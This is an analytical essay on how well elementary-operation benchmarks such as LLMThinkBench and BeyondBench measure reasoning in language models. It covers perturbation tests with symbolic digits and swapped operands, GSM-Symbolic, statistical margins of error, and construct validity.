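Code removes some problems with the specification but not others. It makes unwanted rounding in the mean or a quotient less likely, because the program supplies the digits. But the model still has to choose the right convention for the mode, even though it no longer has to count. Python has two standard functions for the mode, one that returns a single value and one that returns every tied value. On a list with no repeats, the single-value function returns only the first number, which is wrong under LLMThinkBench's definition.

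Tools make a larger difference on harder problems. The current version of the BeyondBench paper reports that, without tools, overall accuracy falls by 16.81% for GPT-5, 15.86% for GPT-5-mini and 43.95% for GPT-5-nano, though its summary of these results doesn't specify whether the figures are percentage points or relative changes. In the LLMThinkBench paper, tools add less than 3 points for any of these models on basic tasks, so most of the decline probably comes from the Medium and Hard Suites. The papers may not be fully comparable, however, because BeyondBench reports GPT-5's 97% on the Easy Suite as a score with tools.

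In the LLMThinkBench paper, enlarging the Tower of Hanoi and N-Queens puzzles lowered accuracy by 23 to 37 points, even with tools. In N-Queens, the board grew from 8 by 8 to 12 by 12, and GPT-5's score fell to 52%. The Tower of Hanoi results are surprising because a correct recursive program works for any number of disks, and seven disks take only 127 moves. A model that wrote such a program and copied its output should do almost as well with seven disks as with five.

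Some models may have written programs that were wrong or too slow, and others may not have used code at all. Saving each program and running it separately on puzzles of several sizes would help find the cause of a failure. If a program solved them all but the model's reply was wrong, the mistake was in running the code or reporting its output. If the program worked only for small puzzles, the model had not written a general procedure.

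## What changes when the numbers, symbols or wording are altered

When a model answers without code, researchers can use a perturbation test to check whether its procedure is general. They change the questions but keep the required operation the same, then compare scores on the two versions. If the change also leaves the difficulty the same, a model with a general procedure should score about as well on both. A model that depends on familiar patterns may do worse on the new version.

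Tests that alter the numbers, symbols or wording can check claims that a single score can't support. For example, low scores on basic arithmetic could come from relying on memorised heuristics, as Srivastava and colleagues suggest, or from applying a general procedure with frequent slips.

### One sum in four versions

Suppose a model can add 57 and 68. The table shows three ways to change the question.

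| Version | Question | Answer | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 + 68 | 125 | none |
| Swapped order | 68 + 57 | 125 | none |
| New symbols | km + rt | zhk | reading four symbols and writing three |
| Base nine | 57 + 68 | 136 | carrying at nine instead of ten |

Every version is a two-column addition with two carries. For someone who adds column by column, every change except swapping the order adds work.

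In the version with new symbols, k stands for 5, m for 7, r for 6, t for 8, z for 1 and h for 2. A model that translates the symbols into digits and back must do seven lookups as well as the two column sums. Adding two ten-digit numbers with an eleven-digit total takes 31 lookups and 10 column sums. If every step is 99% accurate and errors are independent, the model gets 90% of these longer sums right with ordinary digits and 66% with symbols. If the lookups are only 95% accurate, its score with symbols is 18%. The column sums are 99% accurate in all these cases, so the lower scores with symbols come from lookup errors.

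Adding in base nine requires no lookups, but it changes the procedure. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) describes addition in a number base as a rule for what to carry from each pair of digits. To add 57 + 68 in base nine, the model first adds 7 + 8, which is nine plus six, so it writes 6 and carries 1. Then 5 + 6 + 1 is nine plus three, which gives 136. Because the digits look the same as in the ordinary sum, it is easy to answer 125 by mistake, and most people would find this version harder too.

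A model may score lower on sums that use unfamiliar symbols or base nine because they take extra work. A high score is easier to interpret, because a model is unlikely to get many such answers right from patterns it learned on ordinary sums.

### Digits replaced by symbols

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind in *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?* They prepared 100,000 additions, including all combinations of numbers up to 99 and sums of much longer numbers. They also replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols, such as y for 7 and c for 9. The prompt for these symbolic sums includes the steps to follow, two worked examples and an addition table with 55 entries, enough for every pair of digits regardless of order.

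| Model | Ordinary digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 96.1% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 79.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 70 billion | 74.2% | 27.2% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models rely on memorised patterns and have not learned the rules of addition. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes such failures as support for the view that models add by heuristics.

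According to the abstract, symbolic accuracy falls to 7.5%, but four models in the table scored higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro got more than half the symbolic sums right, which would be almost impossible by guessing, so it could often apply the rules of addition in a new notation. The Llama model with extra training in reasoning scored lower than the ordinary one on digits but almost seven times as high on symbols. This suggests that many of the ordinary models' failures came from not working through the steps rather than from being unable to follow the rule.

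One objection is that the symbols add a task. The model has to use an unfamiliar table, keep track of arbitrary letters and write the answer in the same letters. Yan and colleagues couldn't answer this objection just by saying that the prompt supplies everything the model needs, because Sinha and colleagues' experiment with running totals showed that doing so doesn't make a task as easy as the original.

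The long prompt may also lower the score by itself. When Yan and colleagues added rules and worked examples to sums in ordinary digits, performance fell by 81.2% on average. It stayed close to its usual level when the models explained the rules in their own words before answering. Yan and colleagues interpret the drop as a conflict between human rules and the models' own methods. The symbolic sums differ from the ordinary ones in both symbols and prompt, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. A fairer baseline would add the same kind of table and examples to sums in ordinary digits.

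Yan and colleagues also had another model, Phi-4, judge whether each reply added the digits and handled the carries correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 56% of the symbolic sums right, but Phi-4 judged the digit additions correct only 20% of the time and the carries only 25%. A model is unlikely to get that many totals right if its steps are usually wrong, so Phi-4 probably missed many correct steps, or the replies didn't show them.

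After training on ordinary sums, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters improved from 83% to 97% on new ones, while its symbolic score fell from 0.6% to zero. The model may have failed to transfer what it learned, or it may have hardly been able to read the symbols in the first place, in which case better addition could not have raised its symbolic score.

Yan and colleagues also measured how accuracy changed with the length of the numbers. They expected a model that followed a true algorithm to become steadily less accurate as the numbers grew. With ordinary digits, the accuracy of several models fell, rose and fell again, which the researchers take as a sign of memorised patterns. Tokenization is another possible cause, since a model that reads up to three digits at a time may line up six-digit numbers more easily than four-digit ones. With symbols in place of digits, accuracy fell steadily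 with length, as the researchers would expect from a model that followed the algorithm but made slips.

### Swapping the two numbers

Swapping the order of the numbers in a sum is a much fairer change, because the digits, length and carries stay the same. Yan and colleagues counted the pairs that a model consistently got right in one order and wrong in the other over ten attempts. Out of 50,000 pairs, they found 1,771 (3.5%) for Llama 3.3 and 278 (0.6%) for a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters.

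These numbers are too high for random slips. Suppose a model has the same chance p of being right in either order, and "consistently" means all ten times. The chance of ten right answers in one order and ten wrong ones in the other is

2p¹⁰(1 − p)¹⁰

This is greatest when p is one half, and even then only about 0.1 of the 50,000 pairs would qualify. Llama 3.3 must therefore treat the first number differently from the second in some sums.

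This is good evidence that the model's procedure has gaps, but not that the model has memorised sums. For example, it might copy the second number less accurately than the first when certain digits appear together. The effect is also much smaller than the collapse on symbols, although the test is better controlled.

The count is hard to compare across models, because a model that always fails never shows a difference between the two orders. The Qwen model had no pairs with a difference on symbolic sums, but that could be because it was hardly ever right.

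### Symbols that mean something else

A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of unfamiliar symbols. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of replacements for digits and operators, then a sum written with them. In one example, "34825 + 6071 =" becomes "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The correct reply is 40896, or the same number in the new symbols, "is answer the studio ,".

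Other versions of the same sum use nonsense strings, unrelated words or a sentence that calls for no reply. All of them need the same amount of translation, so a difference between their scores comes from the symbols themselves. De Leeuw and colleagues also recorded separately whether the model recognised that it had a sum to do and whether it got it right.

The models nearly always recognised the sum when the words didn't form a request. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 recognised it at every level, but the two reasoning models sometimes didn't. In some versions where the words asked a question, o1 answered that question instead of doing the sum. An answer of "Paris" shows that the model didn't follow the instruction, but doesn't show whether it can add.

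De Leeuw and colleagues also report that misleading meanings significantly reduced the reasoning models' performance. But the test has only five sums, each with its own sentence at every level. Repeating them ten times shows how much a model's replies vary, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold for other sums and sentences.

### Common numbers, common answers and other bases

In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation using ordinary notation, and found that models did better on questions whose numbers appeared more often in their training data. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues treat this correlation as evidence that models match patterns.

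The effect of a number's frequency in text is hard to separate from the effect of difficulty, because common numbers tend to be short or round, which makes them easier to add. A fair comparison would use sums that differ only in how common their numbers are. For example, 365 + 124 and 374 + 115 both come to 489 without a carry, but 365 is much more common in ordinary text than 374.

Newer models make fewer errors on small numbers, so how common those numbers are can have less effect on overall accuracy. GPT-5 and o3 get only about 3% of LLMThinkBench's items wrong. The effect could still be large for rare numbers, because a model that missed 30% of the tenth of items with the rarest numbers, and no others, would also have a 3% error rate. Sorting the wrong answers by how common the numbers are would show whether the errors are concentrated there or spread evenly.

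*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) reports that, on tasks that included counting and sorting, language models do better when the right output is common, even though the task has only one right answer. De Leeuw and colleagues cite similar evidence that likely inputs also help.

A model's accuracy can depend on how common the answer is even if the model does count. Suppose its internal count can't distinguish 29 from 30, and 30 is three times as common in the text it learned from. Its best guess is 30, so it will be right on lists with 30 items and wrong on lists with 29. Favoring the more common number helps more often than it hurts in ordinary text, but it causes errors on a test with randomly chosen list lengths.

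Newer models seem less affected by such changes when sorting. In Herbold's SortBench, GPT-4o's score fell clearly on rare or misleading material, while o3-mini's hardly changed. The rare material was also harder in other ways, so rarity can explain only part of GPT-4o's decline.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested models under changed rules, including addition in unfamiliar number bases. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the study tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks and concluded that the models had some abstract ability but often relied on narrow procedures that didn't transfer well.

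*Reasoning or Reciting?* also includes a comprehension check, a simpler question that tests whether the model has understood the changed rule. For base nine, the check might ask which number comes after 58. The answer is 60, and a model that answers 59 has not understood the base. GPT-4 usually passed the checks but still did much worse under the changed rules, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason for the drop. The two versions can still differ in difficulty, however, because someone who knows that 60 follows 58 in base nine can forget to carry at nine halfway through a sum.

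In most cases the models also did better than chance under the new rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* treats this as a sign of some real ability, and it is the part of the result hardest to explain by recitation.

Those models are now three years old. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 56% on symbolic sums, which shows that it could often apply familiar rules in a new notation. Unlike a new base, though, new symbols don't require a new carry rule. More recent evidence on new rules comes from language tasks. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, models had to follow descriptions of invented languages without any examples, and the right output was often unlike ordinary text. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules by most models. The paper presents this as evidence of abstraction but not of reasoning in general.

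### Word problems with changed numbers

GSM8K is a set of school word problems that researchers have long used to compare models. To make GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of its test questions into templates with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 new versions of each, giving 50 test sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models. Each prompt included eight worked examples before the question, and the models wrote out their steps.

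Scores varied from one set to another. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was in the upper part of the model's range. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that current models imitate steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

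The paper now cites a statistical critique by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), and a simple calculation shows why the variation between sets is weak evidence. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 points

If a model had an 80% chance of getting each question right, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions would typically be about 18 points apart. If instead it always got 60 of the questions right and had an even chance on the other 40, the gap would be about 14 points. Gaps of 12 or 15 points are therefore what chance would produce. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a grade-school student with real understanding wouldn't vary this much. However, a student who understood the math but slipped on one question in five would show the same variation.

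The high scores on the original questions are harder to attribute to chance. If each model were equally likely to score higher or lower on them than on the new versions, the probability of at least 21 of the 25 scoring higher would be less than one in a thousand. But the models all answered the same 100 original questions, so their results aren't independent. If those questions happened to have slightly easier numbers than the new versions, nearly every model would have scored higher on them.

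Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers close to the original ranges and report checking that the models could still do the arithmetic. Contamination remains a plausible explanation for some models, as it was in the experiments with newly generated arithmetic. It would also explain why changing the names lowered accuracy less. A model that has memorized the answer to a question will still get it right if Sophie is renamed Anna, so changing only the names is a poor test for memorized answers. The memorized answer will be wrong if an 8 in the question is changed to 11.

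Other versions of the test make the problems longer. In one problem, a call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. An extra clause lowers the rate again after 25 minutes, and the answer becomes $24. Another takes 25% off bills over $10, and the answer becomes $18. Accuracy fell faster as clauses were added, which Mirzadeh and colleagues see as further evidence against formal reasoning. But the extra clauses change the calculation, so these versions test harder problems, not perturbations of the same problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that each clause can also add several steps.

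### Clauses that don't matter

Irrelevant information had a much larger effect. In one problem from a version called GSM-NoOp, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

When the questions included an irrelevant clause, Phi-3-mini's score fell by over 65 points, and even o1-preview's fell significantly. These drops are far too large to be due to chance. Most models did no better after seeing eight solved versions of the same question without the clause, although some weaker models improved.

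Both models did their sums correctly but chose the wrong operation. GSM-NoOp therefore tests the ability to choose the right operation, which elementary-operation items hardly test. A model could score 100% on LLMThinkBench's sums and still make the mistake of subtracting the small kiwis.

The mistake less clearly shows a lack of understanding. School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a model may have learned to use every number it is given, as many pupils do. Asking the model separately whether a small kiwi still counts as a kiwi would help test this. If it answered yes but still subtracted the five small kiwis, it would have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it.

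These results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how current models perform. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) still cites GSM-Symbolic when it argues that language models predict likely text and don't apply rules. Anyone can use the public templates to make new questions for a current model. But developers could also have trained on them, so a high score now would be weaker evidence of reasoning than in 2024.

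### What a fair comparison needs

A convincing test would first match the difficulty of the original and altered versions. Swapping the numbers keeps the difficulty almost the same. New symbols add work, which the evaluator has to measure separately by giving the same prompt with ordinary digits and by asking the model to translate the symbols without doing any addition.

Suppose a model gets 95% of the ordinary sums right with the long prompt and translates 60% of the symbolic ones without a mistake. If the two kinds of error are independent, it should get 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%, of the symbolic sums right. A score near 57% would not be evidence that the new symbols affect its addition. A score of 20% would mean that something else goes wrong when it has to translate and add in the same task. The evaluator should compare the scores separately for each number length, because long numbers are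 harder both to translate and to add.

The test also needs enough items. With 100 items in each version and scores around 90%, a difference of up to about 8 points could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 items, that margin falls to about 2.6 points. Using the same underlying sums in both versions makes the test more precise. If 60 of 1,000 sums go from right to wrong and 20 go from wrong to right, the score falls by 4 points, with a standard error of about 0.9 points. The evaluator should also use several templates for each version, because the earlier concern about prompt wording applies here.

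Testing people on the altered problems would show whether the change makes them harder even for someone who knows the rule. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) compared people and models in this way on judging whether someone had broken a rule, such as a restaurant's ban on dogs. It used stories from an earlier study and new ones that weren't online when the models were trained. For symbolic addition, the same test would give people the 55-entry table and enough time to use it. If their scores also fell from 99% to 60%, a similar fall in a model's score would be little evidence of memorisation.

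Wrong answers can be as useful as the score because they can show how a model reached them. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues built a benchmark of simple problems with slightly changed conditions, to catch models that give the solution to the original problem. Sums can be checked the same way. If a model's wrong answers in base nine are mostly the base-ten totals, such as 125 for 57 + 68, it is adding in base ten. If they are mostly off by one in a single column, it is probably using the new rule but making small mistakes.

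### How to read the size of a drop

A small drop on a well-matched test suggests that the model's procedure is mostly general, with some help from familiar forms. Llama 3.3 consistently got one order right and the other wrong for only 3.5% of pairs. That rules out a perfectly general procedure but is little evidence that the model depends on memorised sums. If the versions aren't well matched, a small drop may come entirely from the extra work the altered version requires.

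A large drop that remains after these checks would show that the model's success depends on the familiar form of the question. Its success at the operation would then not be evidence of a general procedure, at least not one that covers that change. The drop wouldn't show that the model had stored the original answers, because the heuristics that researchers have found inside models do calculate, but they work on ordinary numbers and might fail on new symbols. Yan and colleagues leave out this possibility by offering only a choice between memorised patterns and learned rules.

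When the score doesn't drop, the model's procedure probably works for both versions, but it may not work for others. A model that adds equally well in either order might still fail in base nine. The items also have to be hard enough for a difference to show. On two-digit sums, a strong model may score close to 100% in every version, even if it makes twice as many mistakes on the unfamiliar ones. If developers have trained the model on symbolic sums or other bases, those versions are no longer unfamiliar, so the evaluator would need to alter the test in a new way.

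## How the scores relate to other measures of reasoning

A procedure that works on every list and in every notation may still be a narrow skill. Before treating scores on sums and sorting as evidence of reasoning, researchers need to compare them with scores on other tasks that require reasoning.

Psychologists use several kinds of evidence to judge what a test measures. Convergent evidence is agreement with other tests of the same ability, so models that rank high on one reasoning test should tend to rank high on another. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement with tests of other abilities. If a reasoning test agrees as closely with a spelling test as with other reasoning tests, it probably measures something broader than reasoning. Predictive evidence shows that scores predict performance elsewhere, such as how often a model makes mistakes in a company's accounts.

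### What 445 benchmarks report

*Measuring what Matters* reviews how often benchmark builders supply such evidence. The reviewers started with 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers, kept 445 that introduced a benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 35% compared their benchmark with others of the same kind. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate because the experts who reviewed the papers did not always agree. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and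 1 is perfect.

Several of the review's eight recommendations apply to elementary-operation tests. Test builders should define the ability, measure its parts separately, and check how much the required answer format affects scores. They should also draw items that represent the whole range of the task. The review's example of a test that doesn't do this is AIME, a competition whose questions use numbers that are easy to work with because calculators aren't allowed. Scores on those questions would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

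LLMThinkBench samples well because it draws its numbers at random from a stated range. Its main table gives each model one average over 14 tasks, so it separates the parts less well.

### Which abilities should go together

Agreement between tests means little until researchers have stated which abilities should be related. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* argues that they should do this before they build a benchmark. A nomological network describes how an ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. Researchers use these relationships to define a term like "reasoning", then check whether test scores are related in the expected ways.

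The paper rejects the psychologist Denny Borsboom's stricter view that a test is valid only if the ability exists inside the test-taker and causes the scores. Researchers have found mechanisms inside models for narrow operations such as addition, but not for anything as broad as reasoning.

The paper suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities as an initial framework, with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Reasoning includes continuing a sequence, solving syllogisms and planning several steps ahead. Reasoning should correlate with other abilities, such as working memory.

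Addition and sorting tasks involve little of what other reasoning tests measure. The number sequences in BeyondBench's Medium Suite are much closer to those tests, and many of the Hard Suite's puzzles involve planning or search. Adding 64 numbers depends heavily on keeping track of a total, so a low score might reflect something more like poor working memory than poor reasoning.

The paper acknowledges that a classification of human abilities may not suit language models. Researchers can check the fit more easily for models than for people, because they can give a single model hundreds of tests.

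### Agreement with harder tests

Srivastava and colleagues' BeyondBench scores allow a rough check of convergent evidence. Across 59 models in their main table, Easy Suite scores correlate at 0.92 with Medium Suite scores and 0.87 with Hard Suite scores, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Medium and Hard Suite scores also correlate at 0.92. These figures exclude the three GPT-5 models, whose scores include tool use.

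Even correlations this high are limited evidence that the tests measure reasoning, because the 59 models range from tiny to very large, and larger or newer models tend to do better on almost any test. A spelling test might also correlate with the Hard Suite. BeyondBench has no suite meant to measure something other than reasoning, so its results can't rule this out.

Among models with similar Medium Suite scores, the Easy Suite hardly helps predict Hard Suite scores. The remaining correlation is about 0.2, which could easily be chance. The Medium Suite's correlation with the Hard Suite is about 0.6 among models with similar Easy Suite scores. Continuing sequences therefore seems to have more in common with solving the puzzles than performing elementary operations does.

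Extra training can also move the scores in different directions.

| Model | Easy Suite | Medium Suite | Hard Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 78.9% | 38.2% | 28.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.2% | 61.4% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 80.5% | 46.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72 billion | 77.5% | 55.4% | 12.6% |

Phi-4-reasoning is much better than Phi-4 at sequences and better at puzzles, but worse at elementary operations. Anyone who used the Easy Suite to measure reasoning would conclude that the extra training had made the model worse at it. The mathematics version of Qwen2.5 is better than the general one at sequences but far worse at puzzles, so the two harder suites don't measure the same ability either.

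### The basic-math paradox

In the LLMThinkBench paper, Srivastava and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 models that score over 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, score below 75% on basic operations. The 32-billion-parameter model averages 72.9% and the 72-billion-parameter model 74.9%. They call this gap the basic-math paradox and suggest that the models rely on memorised heuristics.

A model can score differently on LLMThinkBench and GSM8K without the tests disagreeing, because one test may be harder but still rank models in the same order. Within the Qwen2.5 family, LLMThinkBench scores rise steadily with size, from 21% to 75%, and GSM8K scores would be expected to rise with size too. If the tests did disagree, and both are supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, that would count against at least one of the tests as well as against the models.

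The number of steps could explain much of the gap, even if a model is equally accurate at each step. If a typical word problem takes four steps and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would solve 0.99⁴, or 96%, of the word problems. If sorting takes one step per number, the same model would average 76% on lists of 8, 16, 32 and 64 numbers. The comparison is rough, because some LLMThinkBench tasks use just two numbers and sorting takes more than one step per number.

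"Basic" is also misleading for some items. A third of the multiplication items should have eight factors, each between −1,000 and 1,000, and a typical product has about 20 digits. Finding it takes seven multiplications, and the last usually multiplies an 18-digit number by a three-digit one. School word problems seldom require such long calculations.

Marking conventions can lower the average further. The table shows the most that each cause could lower the 14-task average of a model that made no other mistakes.

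| Cause | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Every product of four or eight numbers is wrong | 4.8 |
| "No mode" when no number repeats | 5.5 |
| Mean rounded to two decimal places, under exact marking | 5.5 |
| Quotient rounded to two decimal places, under exact marking | 6.9 |

Together, these habits would lower the score to about 77%, even if the model never made a mistake in adding, counting, comparing or sorting. If rounded quotients count as correct, the score would be about 84%. The Qwen2.5 models may have only some of these habits, or none. But an average below 75% is weak evidence that a model can't do basic operations.

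The LLMThinkBench paper gives no scores for each task by model, only averages for four groups of tasks.

| Group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Finding the largest or smallest number | 81.2% |
| Counting odd or even numbers | 77.9% |
| Sorting, comparison and arithmetic | 72.3% |
| Mean, median and mode | 64.7% |

Long products and decimals can't explain errors in the first two groups, so some models fail at plain tasks. It is unclear how often they fail, because the table is said to cover all the models but its figures don't match their individual scores. The 53 models average about 59%, but no weighting of the four groups gives an average below 64.7%. The group figures may include stronger models from the paper's other experiments.

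GSM8K scores may also be too high if models have seen the questions before, as the GSM-Symbolic results suggested for some models. The Qwen2.5 result also depends on the set of tasks, since the 72-billion-parameter model scored 80.5% on BeyondBench's larger set of easy tasks.

The BeyondBench paper also reports that models scoring over 90% on benchmarks like GSM8K score only about 50% on "equivalent" generated tasks. But the accompanying figure uses the Hard Suite, which includes puzzles such as Sudoku and N-Queens that are not equivalent to school word problems.

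The paradox does show that a high GSM8K score doesn't guarantee that a model will work reliably with long lists or large numbers. This matters to anyone who wants to use a model for such work, whatever causes the gap.

### Small differences between strong models

GPT-4.1-mini leads the main LLMThinkBench table with 90.23%, just ahead of the larger GPT-4.1 with 89.88%. Srivastava and colleagues say this shows that smaller variants can be preferable in practice. Each model answered 1,400 items, 100 in each of 14 tasks, so the lead is about five correct answers.

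The standard error of a score of 90% on 1,400 items is about

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,400) = 0.8 points

The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √2 times that of a single score, or 1.1 points. A gap must be about 2.2 points to be statistically significant at the 95% level, and this one is 0.35 points. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four.

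The paper's wording could also mean 100 items in each of three batches, which would make 4,200 items per model. The standard error of the difference would then be about 0.65 points, still larger than the gap. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.35 points would take more than 50,000 items per model.

A paired comparison would be more precise if both models answered the same items. But even if they disagreed on only 50 of the 1,400 items, chance alone would typically shift the lead by about seven answers.

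The same two models score 93.3% and 92.2% on BeyondBench's Easy Suite. GPT-4.1-mini is ahead again, but the gap of about one point is also within the margin of error. The gap between each model's scores on the two suites is larger than the gap between the two models.

### Which tasks still separate models

The best models already score near the maximum on elementary-operation tests. Srivastava and colleagues published the LLMThinkBench paper in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on language processing, but the newest models in its tables date from 2025. Two of the models, GPT-5 and o3, score 97%. A model that got every eight-number multiplication problem wrong and everything else right would score 97.6%, so this type of problem alone could account for most of the errors GPT-5 and o3 made.

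BeyondBench's published results also stop at 2025 models. Any later model can gain at most 3 points on the Easy Suite, so its score there would do little to distinguish it from GPT-5 or o3.

| Model | Easy Suite | Medium Suite | Hard Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with tools | 97.3% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| o3 | 97.3% | 82.3% | 61.8% |
| o4-mini | 94.6% | 81.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3% | 75.3% | 59.4% |
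| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.3% | 72.7% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.4% | 77.3% | 56.2% |

The Hard Suite separates these models far better than the other two suites do. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with freely available weights, and GPT-4.1-mini score almost the same on easy tasks but 18 points apart on puzzles. The difference between GPT-5 and o3 is harder to interpret because GPT-5 had tools.

The best possible score on the Medium Suite may be only about 92%. In BeyondBench's main table, about four in five models, both weak and strong, are recorded as giving exactly 92% of their replies in the required format, and no model has a higher figure. A fault in the marking of a few sequence types could cause this. If so, the leading models would be closer to the maximum score than they appear.

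Within the Hard Suite, scores depend heavily on puzzle size. Models typically solve 80% to 90% of four-by-four Sudoku grids but fewer than 10% of nine-by-nine grids. On Graph Coloring, where neighbouring points in a network must get different colours, a GPT-OSS model's score falls only from 100% to 77% as the network grows from 12 points to 40. The Hard Suite average therefore hides large differences, just as the average over elementary tasks does.

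### Whether elementary skills come first

Elementary tests could still be useful evidence about reasoning if complex abilities are built from elementary ones. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters as they learned from text. They gave 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones to copies of each model saved at about 20 points in its training. A simple task might be to turn "run" into "running" or to write a word in capitals. The composite task combines the two by turning "run" into "RUNNING".

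One study recorded when each model first passed a fixed level of accuracy, such as 80%, on each task. Models passed the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Composite tasks usually came after the simple tasks they were made from. Copying came first, then simple changes to words, then logic and simple world knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic came late, along with the more complex reasoning tasks, so it doesn't seem to be something models need before they can do simple logic.

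Part of this order follows from how Liu and colleagues measured it. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time and errors are independent, it gets the combination right 72% of the time. It therefore passes the 80% mark on both simple tasks but not on the composite one, even if combining them adds no difficulty. The researchers also put all the tasks a model never learned in last place, so models that fail to learn the same tasks are counted as agreeing on their order. When the researchers instead measured progress against each model's own best score, the order was no longer consistent.

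The researchers also compared tasks using a model's internal activity, averaged for each task over the questions it had answered correctly. Tasks with similar averages tended to improve at similar times. From this similarity alone, the researchers could predict the learning curve of a composite task they had left out, explaining 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. This is better evidence of shared structure than the order is, but it doesn't show that learning one task causes a model to learn another.

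The BeyondBench scores fit the idea that elementary skills are necessary but not sufficient for harder tasks. Every model in the main table that scores above 40% on the Hard Suite scores at least 84% on the Easy Suite. But SmolLM3, a small open model, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus both score about 69% on easy tasks, while on sequences SmolLM3 scores 10% and Phi-4-reasoning-plus scores 55%. No model in the table is good at puzzles and bad at sums, but this could also be because better models tend to be better at everything.

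### Uses that don't depend on the word "reasoning"

The best reason to keep these tests is that they help developers diagnose problems. Liu and colleagues point out that when a model stops improving on GSM8K during training, the developer can't tell whether the problem is arithmetic, planning or understanding the text. A few hundred sums would check the model's arithmetic with little computation. The tests can also detect damage from compression. Storing weights in four bits cut the smallest Qwen2.5 model's LLMThinkBench score from 21% to 13%, but the largest model lost only about 2 points.

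They can also set a minimum standard of reliability. If a model makes no mistakes on n random items, its true error rate is probably below

3 / n

with 95% confidence. A perfect score on 100 sums is therefore compatible with an error rate of almost 3%. To show that a model makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 sums, an evaluator needs about 3,000 sums without a mistake. A generator can supply them at almost no cost, with numbers of the size and lists of the length that the user's own work requires. Few other tests allow such exact control of difficulty.

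None of these uses requires the tests to measure reasoning, and the name can mislead people who rely on the scores. A developer who thinks the Easy Suite measures reasoning might choose Phi-4 over Phi-4-reasoning for a pattern-finding task, even though the reasoning model does better on such tasks in BeyondBench. Someone else might trust GPT-4.1-mini with a hard planning problem because it scores 93% on easy tasks.

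People who call these reasoning tests can argue that carrying out a procedure correctly is one accepted sense of reasoning, and that most models with poor elementary scores also do badly on harder tests. That justifies treating a very low score as a warning, but not using elementary scores to rank strong models by reasoning ability, since models with almost the same scores on easy tasks can differ widely in their scores on puzzles.
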